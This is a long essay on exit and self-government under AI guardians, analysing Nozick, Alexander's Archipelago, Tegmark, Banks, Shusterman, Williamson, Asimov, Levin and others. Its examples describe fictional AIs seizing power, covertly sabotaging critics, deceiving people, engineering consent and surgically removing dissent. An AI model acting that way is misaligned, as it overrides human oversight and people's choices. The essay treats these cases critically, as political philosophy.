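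Minds could also read people's thoughts, but they regard this as taboo. The *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession*, does it anyway to investigate atrocities, and other ships shun it and call it obscene names. The taboo seems to work well, and in *Look to Windward* the Masaq' Hub respects it even when dealing with an enemy agent. But it is the Minds' own custom, and only other Minds enforce it. Shunning is also a limited punishment, since other Minds still give the *Grey Area* jobs when it suits them.

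Jernau Gurgeh, the brilliant and rather bored game player at the center of *The Player of Games*, shows how a person can be free to refuse and still have little chance of doing so. Special Circumstances wants him to compete in Azad, a complicated game that determines who rules a brutal empire of the same name. Nobody orders him to go, but a drone named Mawhrin-Skel tempts him to cheat in a match, records it, and threatens to ruin his reputation unless he helps it get its old job back. Gurgeh accepts the mission to escape the blackmail. He wins, the empire collapses, and the narrator reveals that Mawhrin-Skel was working for Special Circumstances all along.

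The threat worked because the Culture has so few other punishments. Nobody can take your money or put you in prison, so disgrace is about the worst thing that can happen to you. Norman warns that the drone who tells the story is an unreliable narrator, so some details of the plot against Gurgeh remain uncertain. But on any version, he chose between options that somebody else had arranged. Being able to refuse a Mind's open requests doesn't protect citizens from plans they don't know about.

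### Banks and his critics

Banks called the Culture his personal utopia, and he defended it partly by pointing to exit. He argues that if people can easily change sex, as they can in the Culture, they will soon find out whether their society treats one sex better than the other. People will move to the favoured sex until pressure builds to treat both equally. Similarly, people in the Culture can take drugs at will and without side effects, so if most of them spend their lives in a drugged haze, people will know that something is badly wrong with reality and try to improve it.

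This is very close to Hirschman's account of how exit alerts a failing firm. Banks doesn't extend the argument to people who leave the Culture altogether, though it would be easy to do so. Even then, it would show only that those in charge can learn from departures, not that those who leave or stay have a share in deciding what to do.

Heath, a philosopher, writes that a benevolent technocracy of AIs makes all the important decisions in the Culture, and Jacobs likewise places all power with the Minds. This seems too strong, because the Culture voted on the Idiran War, which was about as important as a decision can be, and the Minds let the losing side leave. But the secret plot against the Affront supports Heath and Jacobs, because pacifists can't secede over a war they don't know anyone is planning.

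Heath also argues that the Culture spreads because people find it so attractive, much as a catchy tune does. Horza, the hero of *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Idirans and complains that the Culture has surrendered to its machines. Heath thinks his real objection is that life in the Culture lacks meaning. A citizen who felt the same could leave for a more serious civilisation, but Contact nudges such civilisations towards the Culture's values, and after a generation or two the leaver's new home may have adopted them.

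Jacobs worries about influence on those who stay. The Minds designed Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think, and in *The Player of Games* a drone notices Gurgeh's personality change after he has spoken another language for a while. Jacobs also points to the Chelgrians, a species with a strict caste system. Contact secretly encouraged reformers among them, which led to a civil war that killed billions. He suspects the Minds can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at managing anyone else. If so, people who emigrate become harder to steer as well as to protect.

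More sympathetic readers see a kind of anarchism. In a 2012 article on Banks, the political scientist Yannick Rumpala treats the Culture as a thought experiment in how AIs could make an anarchist society workable by taking over its administration. Norman is also sympathetic, but argues that the Minds amount to a state because they provide education, health care, defence and security. Citizens overlook this, he argues, because the services are everywhere and nobody pays taxes. He considers the arrangement largely benign, but it helps explain why individuals who leave lose so much. Someone who emigrates from an ordinary country gives up its government but usually keeps their savings and skills, whereas the Culture's government provides nearly everything a person has.

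Several technology billionaires, including Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos, admire the series. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) make the harshest charge against it, that it lends legitimacy to authoritarian politics. They argue that it makes rule by superintelligent machines look normal and treats political conflict as something a good society has outgrown. They compare Special Circumstances to the jurist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a sovereign decides what counts as an emergency and suspends the usual rules during it. Boucher and McAvan don't think Banks intended this. They read the novels as ironic and think the billionaires have missed the irony.

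Schmitt's idea fits the rules for individual leavers rather well, since they may go where they like unless Contact decides to interfere. The Peace Faction is a poor fit. Governments that expect a war tend to close borders and conscript people, and very few would let a large minority leave with its fleets and territory. If the novels lead readers to accept rule by machines, they also show a ruler that lets its opponents go when it most needs unity. But the billionaires could admire the Minds' power without copying this restraint.

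### Can people really leave?

Judged by the six questions, the Culture does well for groups and less well for individuals. Both have somewhere to go, since the galaxy contains a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations and hundreds of minor ones, and a group with ships can build its own world. But individuals lose far more by leaving. The Peace Faction lost little besides its ties to the majority, while someone who emigrates alone loses the Culture's technology, most of their safety and nearly everyone they know.

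Citizens can easily find out about life outside the Culture. They have a vast public library, and at times up to a tenth of them are travelling in space. But Contact supplies much of the news about other civilisations and can withhold it, as it did with Azad.

It is harder to judge whether the Culture's citizens can want to leave. The best evidence that they can is that so many do leave. A population engineered to stay would be unlikely to have produced the Peace Faction, the Elench, Linter and Genar-Hofoen. But citizens speak a language shaped by the Minds, carry genes their ancestors altered, and have glands that can supply contentment on demand. This engineering may keep some people at home who would otherwise have left, and the novels don't show how many.

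The Culture generally lets former members return, and parts of the Peace Faction rejoined after the war. A faction can return whenever it likes because it has ships and can call the Minds. The right to return is much harder to use for someone who has given up their terminal and settled on a planet that doesn't know the Culture exists. Contact would hear their request only if it were watching them, so their return may depend on the same supervision that limits their freedom.

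A seceding fleet can partly protect its own exit, since its Minds are a match for most of the Minds that might try to stop it. An individual has to rely on Contact, which escorts leavers out, sets the conditions and decides when to interfere. If Contact treated a leaver unfairly, the leaver's best hope would be that some other Mind noticed and objected.

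## A choice of communities under one AI guardian

The Peace Faction left the Culture's authority and took its habitats with it. Some imagined societies offer an easier kind of exit, with many communities under different rules, free travel between them, and one guardian that keeps the peace. Someone who dislikes a community can move out the same afternoon but has no way to leave the guardian's authority.

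How much self-government such an arrangement allows depends mostly on which decisions people can't escape by moving, and on who makes them.

### Nozick's worlds

The best-known version comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick and involves no AI. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that the state should do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. He knew this sounded uninspiring, so in the last part of the book he tries to show that such a state would let everyone look for their own utopia.

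Nozick begins with a thought experiment in which you can create any world, inhabitants included, just by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone in your world can imagine another and go there, and you can't stop them. He calls a world that everyone may leave an association, and a world that keeps some people in an "east-berlin". An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association that they would rather join.

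If you created a world in which you were an absolute monarch and everyone else worked for you, it would not be stable. Your subjects would be better off in the same world without you, so they would imagine that world and move there. People would also leave any small group that lived off them. An association is stable only if no group of its members could all do better by themselves, a condition close to the one that defines what game theorists call the core.

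Nozick also concludes that each member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution, meaning the difference their presence makes to the others. If a doctor's presence would be worth 100 to a village, the villagers won't give up more than 100 to get her, since they would then be better off without her. But if they offer 60, another village that values her equally can offer 70, and a third can offer 80. She can imagine any number of such villages, so the offers rise until one reaches about 100. An association can follow another principle, such as equal shares, only if all its members prefer it, because anyone who disagreed would leave.

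Nozick admits he can't prove that stable associations exist. If a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of well-being and divides them equally, each member gets *n*. Everyone would then gain by moving to a larger community, and no community would keep its members. A creator could also cheat by imagining people who want nothing more than to be his slaves and so would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids creators to give people a built-in preference for the world they are in, or a personal history that the creator knows will produce one. An AI that raises and educates everybody would find this rule hard to keep.

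The real world differs from the model in four ways. We can't create the people we would like to live with, so a community may attract too few members to survive. Communities interfere with one another and sometimes attack. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes money and effort. And some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving.

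Nozick therefore needs a central authority to stop communities from invading each other, resolve disputes they can't settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Within these limits people can found whatever communities they like, and many may be illiberal, as in Kukathas's archipelago. A community may ban books or require every member to share income.

Nozick thought this was also the best way to discover what a good society is like. People try out many communities and abandon or change the ones they dislike, whereas he knew of nobody who could design a whole society in advance. A superintelligence might be able to do what he thought impossible, but he also insisted that people had to test ideas by living them, not just by simulating them on a computer.

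Nozick saw that leaving a community is harder than never joining it. Telling people to leave if they don't like it is a poor answer to someone who has lived there for thirty years and now sees its character changing. Nozick suggests that people's contracts could entitle them to compensation for such changes, which they could use to move. He leaves other problems open, including what people may take with them when they leave and how children would learn about other communities.

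He also leaves open who controls the central authority, saying he has nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. This is reasonable for weak human states, since people have centuries of experience restraining them. The gap would be much larger if the central authority were more capable than all the communities combined.

Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, notes that people in this scheme can choose their association but not the "meta-association", his word for the framework around all the associations, so they have to live under it even if they would prefer a different one. He argues that wishes about the framework conflict in a way that wishes about one's own community do not. If a missionary wants the whole world to share her faith and an atheist wants to abolish religion everywhere, no arrangement can satisfy both, but each can have a community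 run the way they want. This is a good answer to someone who demands the framework of their choice, but self-government requires only a share in deciding on the framework, which people can have even if some of them dislike the result.

Bader also warns that people may stay in a community because moving costs too much, because someone is forcing them to stay, or because someone has changed what they want. Nozick's creators may not tamper with people's wishes, but Bader finds nothing in the argument for the real-world framework that rules out such tampering. That argument depends only on whether people now prefer the community they are in, so a brainwashed population would satisfy it.

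### The Archipelago

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a similar scheme to address a different worry. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), he considers the liberal rule that people may do anything that doesn't harm others. Read strictly, the rule leaves out real but indirect harms, such as those of tobacco advertising, or of the open boxes of doughnuts his colleagues kept bringing to work while he was on a diet. But counting indirect harms would give everyone a reason to ban everyone else's way of life, so Alexander proposes letting people live apart.

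In his story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to sustain a colony. Conservative Christians start one community, free-market enthusiasts another, and people who want to lose weight a third, where nobody may leave doughnuts lying around. The wizard then sets up a common government, UniGov, whose army prevents invasions and stops communities from emitting carbon that harms the others. No community may broadcast to another that doesn't want to listen.

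UniGov's most important job is to protect people who want to leave, especially the young. Alexander imagines a lesbian atheist who grows up among the conservative Christians. She can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and if her community tries to stop her, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Every child attends a UniGov class about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital admits anyone, so people who leave always have somewhere to go. Many real emigrants lack reliable information, a powerful protector or a guaranteed destination.

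Alexander raises the objection that people may not use their exit rights. He points out that Americans can move to a state with different taxes and gun laws, and many could move to Canada, but few do so for political reasons because they have jobs, homes, friends and families where they are. An AI guardian could remove part of this obstacle by providing a home and an income anywhere, but it couldn't move a person's friends unless they wanted to go too.

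Another objection is that the story is irrelevant to actual politics because the real world has no wizard and no empty archipelago. Alexander agrees that the Archipelago isn't a practical plan, but he uses it as a standard of comparison. A country can become slightly more like it, for instance by letting an unpopular religious group run its own law school. This seems a fair use of a thought experiment, and in much science fiction the empty territory exists anyway.

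A harder problem is that UniGov has to settle some of the arguments that the Archipelago was meant to avoid. Carbon emissions are a fairly clear case of one community harming another. The case is less clear when one island breeds dangerous viruses for research, or another teaches its children to despise the neighbours. UniGov has to decide which of these counts as a harm, so the old quarrel about indirect harms moves to UniGov. It also decides what to teach in the class that gives children a "non-brainwashed view of the world". Some parents will think this class does their children more damage than anything else in the Archipelago, and they can't move to an island without it.

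Alexander doesn't explain who runs UniGov, who writes its curriculum or how the islanders could replace it. They pay taxes to it, including a surcharge for people who use one island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them. He supposes that most islanders are proud of UniGov and happy to pay.

Elections for UniGov would give the islanders a voice in the framework, in addition to their right to leave each island. But a majority might vote to close the embassies, and then the lesbian atheist could not leave her island. Nozick had a similar danger in mind when he wrote that the framework "should be fixed as voluntary". Voters could abolish the right to leave unless there were some rules they could not change, and somebody else would have to have chosen those rules.

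### Tegmark's sectors

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes twelve possible futures after the arrival of advanced AI. In the one he calls "benevolent dictator", a superintelligence runs the Earth for the good of humans and has divided it into sectors to suit different tastes.

There is a sector for learning, one for art and one for parties. Religious sectors enforce the rules of particular faiths, and in the traditional sector people grow their own food without fearing famine. A very fast transport system links all the sectors, so people can spend a week studying physics, the weekend at parties and a few days at the beach. Wherever children are born, the AI teaches them that they are free to move elsewhere.

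Local rules vary a great deal, and the libertarian sector has none. If someone breaks a local rule, the AI usually offers a choice between the local punishment and permanent banishment from the sector. Tegmark's example is two women who fall in love in a sector that punishes homosexuality with prison. They can go to jail, or leave their home and never see their old friends again unless the friends leave too. The right to leave lets them avoid prison, but it doesn't require the sector to change its rule.

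Some rules apply in every sector, including the libertarian one, which has no local rules. Nobody may harm others, make weapons or try to build a rival superintelligence, and the AI limits how many children people have. Everyone wears a bracelet or an implant through which the AI can watch, sedate, punish or kill them. People who break the rules go to a prison sector for retraining.

The AI enforces these rules and appears to have written them. It got its power from the Omegas, a small team at a technology company who secretly built an AI named Prometheus and used it to take over the world. In this version of the story, the Omegas hand control to Prometheus after learning how to give it the goal of human flourishing. Everyone else can choose a sector but had no say in choosing the ruler or its purpose.

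Tegmark lists several complaints that people in this world cannot resolve by moving. Some people want larger families, some scientists want to build their own superintelligence, and some people want humans to have more say in shaping society. Those who want more say keep quiet because they think challenging the AI would be suicidal. These complaints suggest that some people suffer without choosing to, although Tegmark writes that anyone who suffers does so by their own free choice because the AI offers so many ways to be happy.

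The communities are also less independent than Nozick's or Alexander's. Any group in the Archipelago can ask for a ship and found a colony, but in Tegmark's world the AI sets up the sectors, and he doesn't mention residents founding any. He says people are "initially" free to move between sectors but doesn't explain the word, which may refer only to people who later go to prison. If the AI closed the borders, though, the residents couldn't stop it.

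A guardian could decide much less. In another of Tegmark's scenarios, an AI called the Gatekeeper aims only to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence, with as little interference as possible. It monitors researchers, discourages them and, as a last resort, may erase their memories of their discoveries. People make all other decisions themselves, so they keep far more self-government than in the sectors. But the Gatekeeper would not intervene if a town stopped people from leaving, because that has nothing to do with its aim.

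### The Thunderhead

Neal Shusterman's trilogy *Arc of a Scythe* (2016–2019) follows an AI guardian, the Thunderhead, whose relations with people break down. The Thunderhead grew out of cloud computing and now controls every government on Earth. TV Tropes describes the world it runs as free of war, disease and inequality.

The Thunderhead governs most places in much the same way, but it sets aside Charter Regions for social experiments. Texas has very few laws, and nobody in Nepal is allowed to have a job. According to the Arc of a Scythe Wiki, the Thunderhead linked the minds of everyone in the Antarctic region of RossShelf, which people call the closest it ever came to a mistake. It now links their minds only while they dream. People can join or leave a Charter Region as they please.

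Nozick also wanted a world full of social experiments, but he wanted the people living in the communities to run them. In the Charter Regions, the Thunderhead decides what to test, and residents volunteer to take part. They can leave if a region goes badly, but the Thunderhead decides whether the experiment continues.

People can't move out of reach of the scythes, an order of humans who permanently kill some people to keep the population down. The Thunderhead could save the victims, but a strict separation of powers forbids it to interfere. In the second novel, according to Gale's description, "All it can do is observe". So unelected humans, some of them cruel, control the worst thing that can happen to anyone in this world.

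The Thunderhead also labels people who persistently misbehave "unsavory" and stops speaking to them. The label belongs to the person, so moving to another region wouldn't remove it. Unsavory people still have food, a home and medical care, but they lose an adviser that most of them have talked to since childhood, and have to deal with human officials instead. This is a real punishment for Greyson Tolliver, a neglected boy whom the Thunderhead more or less brought up.

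At the end of the second novel, the scythes' island capital sinks with their leaders on it. The Thunderhead then classes everybody on Earth except Greyson as unsavory. It keeps supplying electricity, food and medicine but answers only him. Here the ruler withdraws, though only partly, since it stops talking to people but keeps its power over them. People can no longer ask it for anything or complain to it, so they lose whatever voice they had. They depend on the Thunderhead for nearly everything and it needs very little from them, so they have nothing to withdraw in return.

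In the last novel, the Thunderhead secretly builds starships on a Pacific atoll, and some people leave Earth and its scythes. But every ship carries Cirrus, a new AI that the Thunderhead has created to look after the settlers, so they still live under a guardian they didn't choose.

### Local freedom and common rules

A free choice of communities is arguably worth more than a vote on the framework. One person's vote among eight billion will almost certainly never change the outcome of a world election, but her choice among a thousand communities immediately changes the rules she lives under. The rules that vary between communities also affect daily life most, such as how schools teach, how people work and whom they may marry.

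A community can also govern itself in these matters. For example, three hundred people who farm in the traditional sector might meet every month to decide about water, fields and the school. If the AI lets their decisions stand, they control more of their common life than most people do in a present-day democracy. They didn't choose the universal rules, but few citizens of old democracies voted for their constitution either.

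The comparison with a constitution is only partly convincing, because citizens can usually amend one, even if it takes a very large majority. A town in a democracy may have few powers, but its residents vote for the parliament that decides what those powers are. The three hundred farmers have no such vote. If the AI decided to run all schools itself, every village would lose control of its school, and moving to another village wouldn't help.

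More communities would not help either, since the limit on children would be the same in all of them. Some decisions also have to be made for everybody at once, such as whether humanity should settle other planets or build another superintelligence. Tegmark compares his AI's Earth to an all-inclusive pleasure cruise. Passengers can change cabins and restaurants as often as they like without gaining any influence over where the ship goes.

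Little is lost if the common rules are few, as defenders of the framework can reply, but it is difficult to keep them few and also make the right to leave real. To help a girl leave a closed community, the guardian has to teach her about other places, keep a capital open or make some communities accept strangers, and collect taxes to pay for it all. Each of these powers has a good reason behind it but adds a decision that nobody can escape by moving. UniGov protects her well but decides far more than the Gatekeeper, which takes hardly any decisions away from people and does nothing for her.

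A choice of communities therefore doesn't make up for having no say over the framework. It leaves fewer matters that people must decide together, which greatly helps someone who mainly wants to live in her own way among like-minded neighbours, but does very little for someone who wants a say in how many children people may have. He would need a vote on the universal rules, and the AI would have to carry out the result even when it disagreed. Changing the right to leave might require a very large majority.

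## AI societies with no exit or a false one

Nobody can escape the reach of Tegmark's AI, but people can at least move between sectors. Other writers have imagined AIs and central computers that look after people about as well but give them even less freedom. Some chase down anyone who runs. Others forbid death, let people in but not out, or rule so quietly that nobody knows there is anything to leave. In Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day*, people escape to islands and learn only later that the computer intended them to go there.

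A way out would help a great deal in some of these societies, but in others the main problem would remain.

### Pursuit and surgery

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, and Ben Bova later reprinted it in *The SF Hall of Fame Volume Two A*. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. He finds a new shop selling humanoids, small black robots all controlled by one computer on a distant planet, Wing IV. They follow a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

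The takeover is polite and mostly legal. A humanoid asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its services, and when he refuses, it tells him, "You have no choice, really." His business fails because his customers all want humanoids, and the bank, now staffed by humanoids, has him declared bankrupt. His wife Aurora has accepted a free trial. At first the humanoid in her kitchen says it will leave if she asks, but over the following weeks it takes away her cooking, needles, car and novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. When she asks in tears whether they can ever get rid of the humanoids, one nearby answers that they exist to serve all men forever. Her son tries to run away, but a humanoid recognises him on the road and takes him back to school.

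The family's lodger, an old man named Sledge, has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years. He invented them after a war fought with his own discoveries had ruined his planet, and he hoped they would end war. When he saw that people living under them had nothing left to do, he tried to change the Prime Directive, and the humanoids expelled him from Wing IV. Since then he has moved from planet to planet, publishing his science on several of them so that people could defend themselves. Each time, the humanoids arrived too soon. Under the Prime Directive, they must protect people who know this dangerous science more closely than anyone else.

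Sledge also has a personal guarantee, an order he built into the humanoids' central brain that they must not touch him, hinder him or enter his home unless he asks. It mostly works for decades. The humanoids once capture his ship and operate on his companions, but they let him go. The guarantee fails whenever he becomes a threat. When he and Underhill build a weapon on the kitchen table to destroy Wing IV, a humanoid breaks the lock, switches the weapon off and explains that Sledge's freedom is subordinate to the Prime Directive. The humanoids had known about the weapon and let him finish it because they wanted its source of power.

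Sledge collapses and gives up his immunity so that the humanoids will treat him. The next day he is cheerful, his head is bandaged, and he thinks whoever designed them did a wonderful job. The humanoids tell Underhill they removed a tumour that had been causing delusions. On the way home, Underhill hurriedly tells his driver that he is perfectly happy too and "You won't have to operate on me."

This society fails at least three of the six questions about whether people can leave. Any refuge lasts only until the next ship arrives, surgery removes the wish to go, and the only guarantor is the ruler. The humanoids are nevertheless sincere. They want nothing for themselves except the means to go on serving, and even their lie about the tumour is meant to keep people content. They care about people's safety and contentment but give no weight to what people want to do with their lives.

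In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery 1991), Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico. His mother was afraid of scorpions, wild animals and kidnappers, and kept him in a crib for too long. He felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them, and this left him with a lasting distrust of kindly protection. He made the connection to the story only long afterwards. When he wrote it, soon after the Second World War, he was thinking about the atomic bomb and about well-meant inventions that turn out badly. The crib is a good comparison, except that his mother presumably meant the confinement to be temporary and the humanoids do not.

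Underhill mainly wants to run his business and open his own doors, so a planet that the humanoids left alone would make an enormous difference to him. But they couldn't offer him one and still follow their Directive, because people who leave may get hurt. Sledge had wanted to change the Directive so that people could "risk their lives if they pleased". That change would allow people to leave, and it would also fix most of what is wrong at home, since the humanoids would no longer have a reason to confiscate a boy's football. It would not give anyone a say in how the humanoids govern. Sledge wrote the Directive by himself, and the defences he built around it now prevent everyone, including him, from changing it.

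### Quiet demotion

The Machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) are supercomputers that plan the economies of Earth's four regions in 2052. They interfere so little that hardly anyone notices they are in charge. Human officials still hold all the posts, and the highest is the elected World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley.

Byerley is worried about small errors. There is too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and the mercury mines at Almadén in Spain are doing badly. He discovers that the people responsible tend to belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of executives and other powerful men who dislike taking instructions from the Machines. He concludes that they are disobeying to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the Society.

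Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Disobedience can't have caused them, because disobeying a Machine doesn't work. It learns how each executive disobeys and allows for it. If a manager always makes a tenth more than he is told to and the Machine wants 110 tonnes, it will tell him to make 100. The Machines must not harm humanity, and they believe humanity would suffer without them, so they use the errors to move their opponents out of positions where they could do damage. One man loses his factory but gets another job, and nobody is badly hurt.

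The Machines defeat voice without silencing anybody. Members of the Society can hold meetings and give speeches, but the influential ones keep losing their influence, and as far as they know, they have just been unlucky or bad at business. A government that imprisons its critics at least shows the public that they exist. Byerley is in the same position as the Society, although he governs billions of people. Calvin predicts that if he tries to ban the Society, everything he does will run into trouble. When he asked a Machine about the errors, it told him that "The matter admits of no explanation", which she takes to mean that the truth would make people unhappy.

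This society most clearly fails the test of whether people can know their situation, since nobody looks for a way out of a government they don't know they have. They would also have nowhere to go, because the four regions cover the inhabited Earth. The Machines' benevolence seems sincere, though Calvin admits that her whole account is a guess. She finds the arrangement rather wonderful and argues that humanity never controlled its own future, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand. That is partly true, but the Machines, unlike a drought, single out the people who complain about them.

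Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, notes that Asimov's and Williamson's machines follow nearly the same rules but that the two writers judge them in opposite ways. He reads both stories as about government. Asimov's Machines make a planned economy work, and the businessmen who resist are parasites whom the Machines may humanely push aside. Williamson's humanoids take over all private property and use people's welfare as a reason to abolish their freedom. This reading fits the politics of the 1940s well, but differences in how the machines behave also explain some of the difference in verdict. The Machines treat hurt pride as a harm and go to great lengths to prevent it, so they leave people their jobs, their offices and their belief that they are in control, while the humanoids wait until people are miserable and then operate on them.

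Suppose one region could switch off its Machine and govern itself. It would probably be poorer, but its people would decide their own affairs, which is a real gain. This exit would change almost nothing, however, unless the Machines first told people what was going on, because people need to know that to make the choice. Once told, many might prefer to stay and vote on what the Machines may do.

### A world without death

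Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994 and published online in 2002, takes the duty to prevent harm about as far as it can go. A programmer named Lawrence builds an AI, Prime Intellect, that must not, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. After gaining the power to rearrange matter at will, it cures Caroline, a woman dying of cancer, and moves all of humanity into a simulated world where nobody can die and everyone can have whatever they want.

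Caroline resents this. She becomes famous among the Death Jockeys, people who compete at dying in inventive ways. They make contracts telling Prime Intellect to ignore their pleas for help until they are dead. It agrees because it can revive them immediately afterwards, so Caroline has died many times and always woken up.

Death is an odd kind of exit, since the dead cannot govern themselves. Prime Intellect controls the entire universe, so people who dislike its society have nowhere else to go, and the society fails the first of the six questions completely. There is no guarantor either. Lawrence gave the AI a duty to obey people, but as in Asimov's laws, the duty to prevent harm comes first. Nearly any important order conflicts with that duty when the AI can see harm everywhere. Williams's *Prime Intellect and the Singularity* calls this a "Second Law lock-out", after the law of obedience,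 and blames the faulty goals that Lawrence gave the AI. Sledge's immunity failed for the same reason, since he too had built an AI that would listen to him except when it mattered most. Prime Intellect is also as sincere as the humanoids, and much more generous.

Caroline and Lawrence bring Prime Intellect down and find themselves in a wilderness, apparently alone. Caroline couldn't leave by herself, so she could only get out by ending the society for everyone, including the many people who liked it. This is a strong argument for providing an exit, even from the ruler's point of view.

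An exit would fix more here than in any of the other stories. Caroline complains that her life has no meaning when nothing is at stake. If Prime Intellect set aside a world where death was permanent and let people move there after a year to think it over, she would have most of what she wanted, and the others could keep their paradise. People who each have their own simulated worlds also share few affairs to vote on. Prime Intellect would still control the universe, so the settlers would have to trust it not to change its mind and rescue them.

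### A door that opens one way

In the story *Friendship is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous author Iceman, a studio builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game based on a toy company's cartoon about ponies. According to TV Tropes, her one basic drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies", and it has to be "completely consensual". She concludes that she can do this best if people become ponies, so she offers to scan their brains, a process that destroys the brains, and to let the copies live in a simulated country called Equestria.

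CelestAI may not upload anyone who hasn't agreed, so everyone formally has a veto. But her rule doesn't restrict how she gets people to agree. She understands human psychology better than any human, and as TV Tropes observes, she gains enough influence over the outside world to arrange events so that almost anyone would say yes. Whether engineered agreement counts as consent is a wider problem, but the veto gives little protection to someone who wants to be left alone.

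Refusing also becomes harder as other people accept. A town can manage without its first few emigrants, but once the doctors, electricians and shopkeepers have gone, someone who hated the idea of Equestria may have to choose between uploading and living without a hospital. Civilisation slowly collapses around the holdouts as their neighbours accept CelestAI's good offers, so she doesn't need to threaten anyone.

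In this story, as in the others, people can't leave the AI's society, but here they can't stay out of it either. They can't return because their brains no longer exist, and after a while there is little on Earth to go back to. Beforehand, they can learn what life inside is like only from CelestAI, who controls everything that anyone in Equestria sees. Yet she is sincere, and she gives people lives they enjoy and makes them friends who suit them perfectly. *MLP*, an essay on the cartoon's fans, reports that readers split evenly over whether the story describes a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that it would be hell, but better than the world today.

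It would help if people could spend a year in Equestria and then return to a human body, because they would no longer have to risk everything on a promise. But CelestAI would still have that year to influence them, and a way back would not help people who never wanted to go. Those people need a limit on what she may do to the outside world, such as a rule that she must leave enough people and resources for human towns to keep going. Her makers required individual consent but wrote no rule to protect the society that everyone else depended on.

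### A city afraid of the desert

In Arthur C. Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), nobody guards the exits of the enclosed city of Diaspar, but the thought of going outside terrifies its citizens. The story is set more than two billion years from now, and a Central Computer runs the city. It makes the citizens' bodies, stores their minds when their lives end, and brings them back much later, so nearly everyone has lived there before. They believe that invaders once drove humanity back from the stars and spared it on condition that it never left Earth. Alvin, the hero, has had no earlier lives and doesn't share the others' fear of going outside.

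The designers of Diaspar planted the fear, and the story about the invaders is a myth. Diaspar therefore fails on whether people can know what is outside and whether they can want to go there. But the designers planned for the possibility that they were wrong. At long intervals the computer creates a "Unique" like Alvin, and it helps him find an old underground railway that still runs from a hidden station beneath the city.

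The railway takes Alvin to Lys, a green country where people farm, grow old and die, and communicate by telepathy. Fourteen earlier Uniques had made the same journey and stayed, so Diaspar learned nothing from them. The people of Lys, who have no AI ruler, are just as anxious to stay isolated. They will let Alvin go home only if they can first erase his memories of Lys. He escapes with his memories, finds a buried starship, learns the true history of humanity and brings the two societies back together. An exit for rare individuals did little for Diaspar until one of them could return and describe what he had seen.

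The Central Computer seems sincere, because it faithfully carries out a plan that its long-dead makers thought was best for humanity. Adding an exit would not have helped, because Diaspar already had a railway out, and its citizens were too afraid to use it even if signs had shown them the way. The remedy is to remove the fear. Near the end of the novel, Alvin's old tutor loses his in an artificial dream and travels to Lys. Even then, the plan for Diaspar remains in force until the citizens decide to change it, and the railway does not ensure that they will.

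### The islands in *This Perfect Day*

In Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970), a central computer called UniComp, or Uni, runs the world and decides where people live, what work they do, whom they marry and whether they may have children. Everyone wears a bracelet and touches it to scanners, so Uni can always track them. Monthly drug doses keep them placid and cooperative. There is no war or hunger and very little crime. People die at about sixty-two, supposedly of old age, but Uni has them killed with an overdose.

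Chip, the hero, joins a small group who have learned how to get their doses reduced. He and another member, Lilac, study old maps in a museum and notice islands that have disappeared from the modern ones. They wonder whether people the drugs couldn't control might have escaped there. The group's leader tells them this is nonsense, although he knows such people exist. Then Chip's adviser catches him, and a course of stronger treatment makes him docile again for years.

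An earthquake delays one of his treatments. He begins to think clearly, shields his arm from the next dose, and takes Lilac away by force. When her drugs wear off, she comes willingly. They find an abandoned boat on a beach and sail to Majorca, where other escapees live. There they learn that Uni knows all about the islands. The study guide site SuperSummary describes Uni's strategy as banishing all nonconformists to the islands to keep them apart from everyone who takes the drugs. Levin plants the evidence well in advance. TV Tropes lists the boat on the beach and the blue patches covering the islands on the old maps among the clues that readers may recognise only on a second or third reading.

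Chip and Lilac marry and have a child, but he can't forget the people on the mainland. He recruits a few islanders to blow up Uni's cooling system. Just before they reach it, one of them draws a gun and leads the rest to a luxurious city underneath the computer, where the programmers, the hidden human rulers of the world, live. Their leader, Wei, founded the system and has stayed alive by having his head transplanted onto young bodies. Wei congratulates the rebels. The attack was a test, and everyone clever enough to get that far is to become a programmer.

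### Why a ruler might build an exit

The programmers could hunt down the people the drugs don't work on, as the humanoids would, but from their point of view the islands are a better solution.

First, the islands stop dissent from spreading. Suppose ten people have shaken off the drugs, and each of them wakes one friend a year, as the group woke Chip. If they all stay on the mainland, they will number more than ten thousand after ten years. If half of those who are awake leave for the islands every year, there will still be only ten. Hirschman knew that departures can rid a ruler of critics, but a ruler usually has to wait for them to leave, whereas Uni makes sure they have a boat.

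The people who stay behind learn nothing from the dissenters' departure. Emigrants normally write home, and neighbours who see an empty house can infer that somebody found life elsewhere more attractive. Here, the islands aren't on the map, nobody comes back from them, and the drugs keep the neighbours from wondering. So the programmers get rid of the dissenters without encouraging anyone else to leave.

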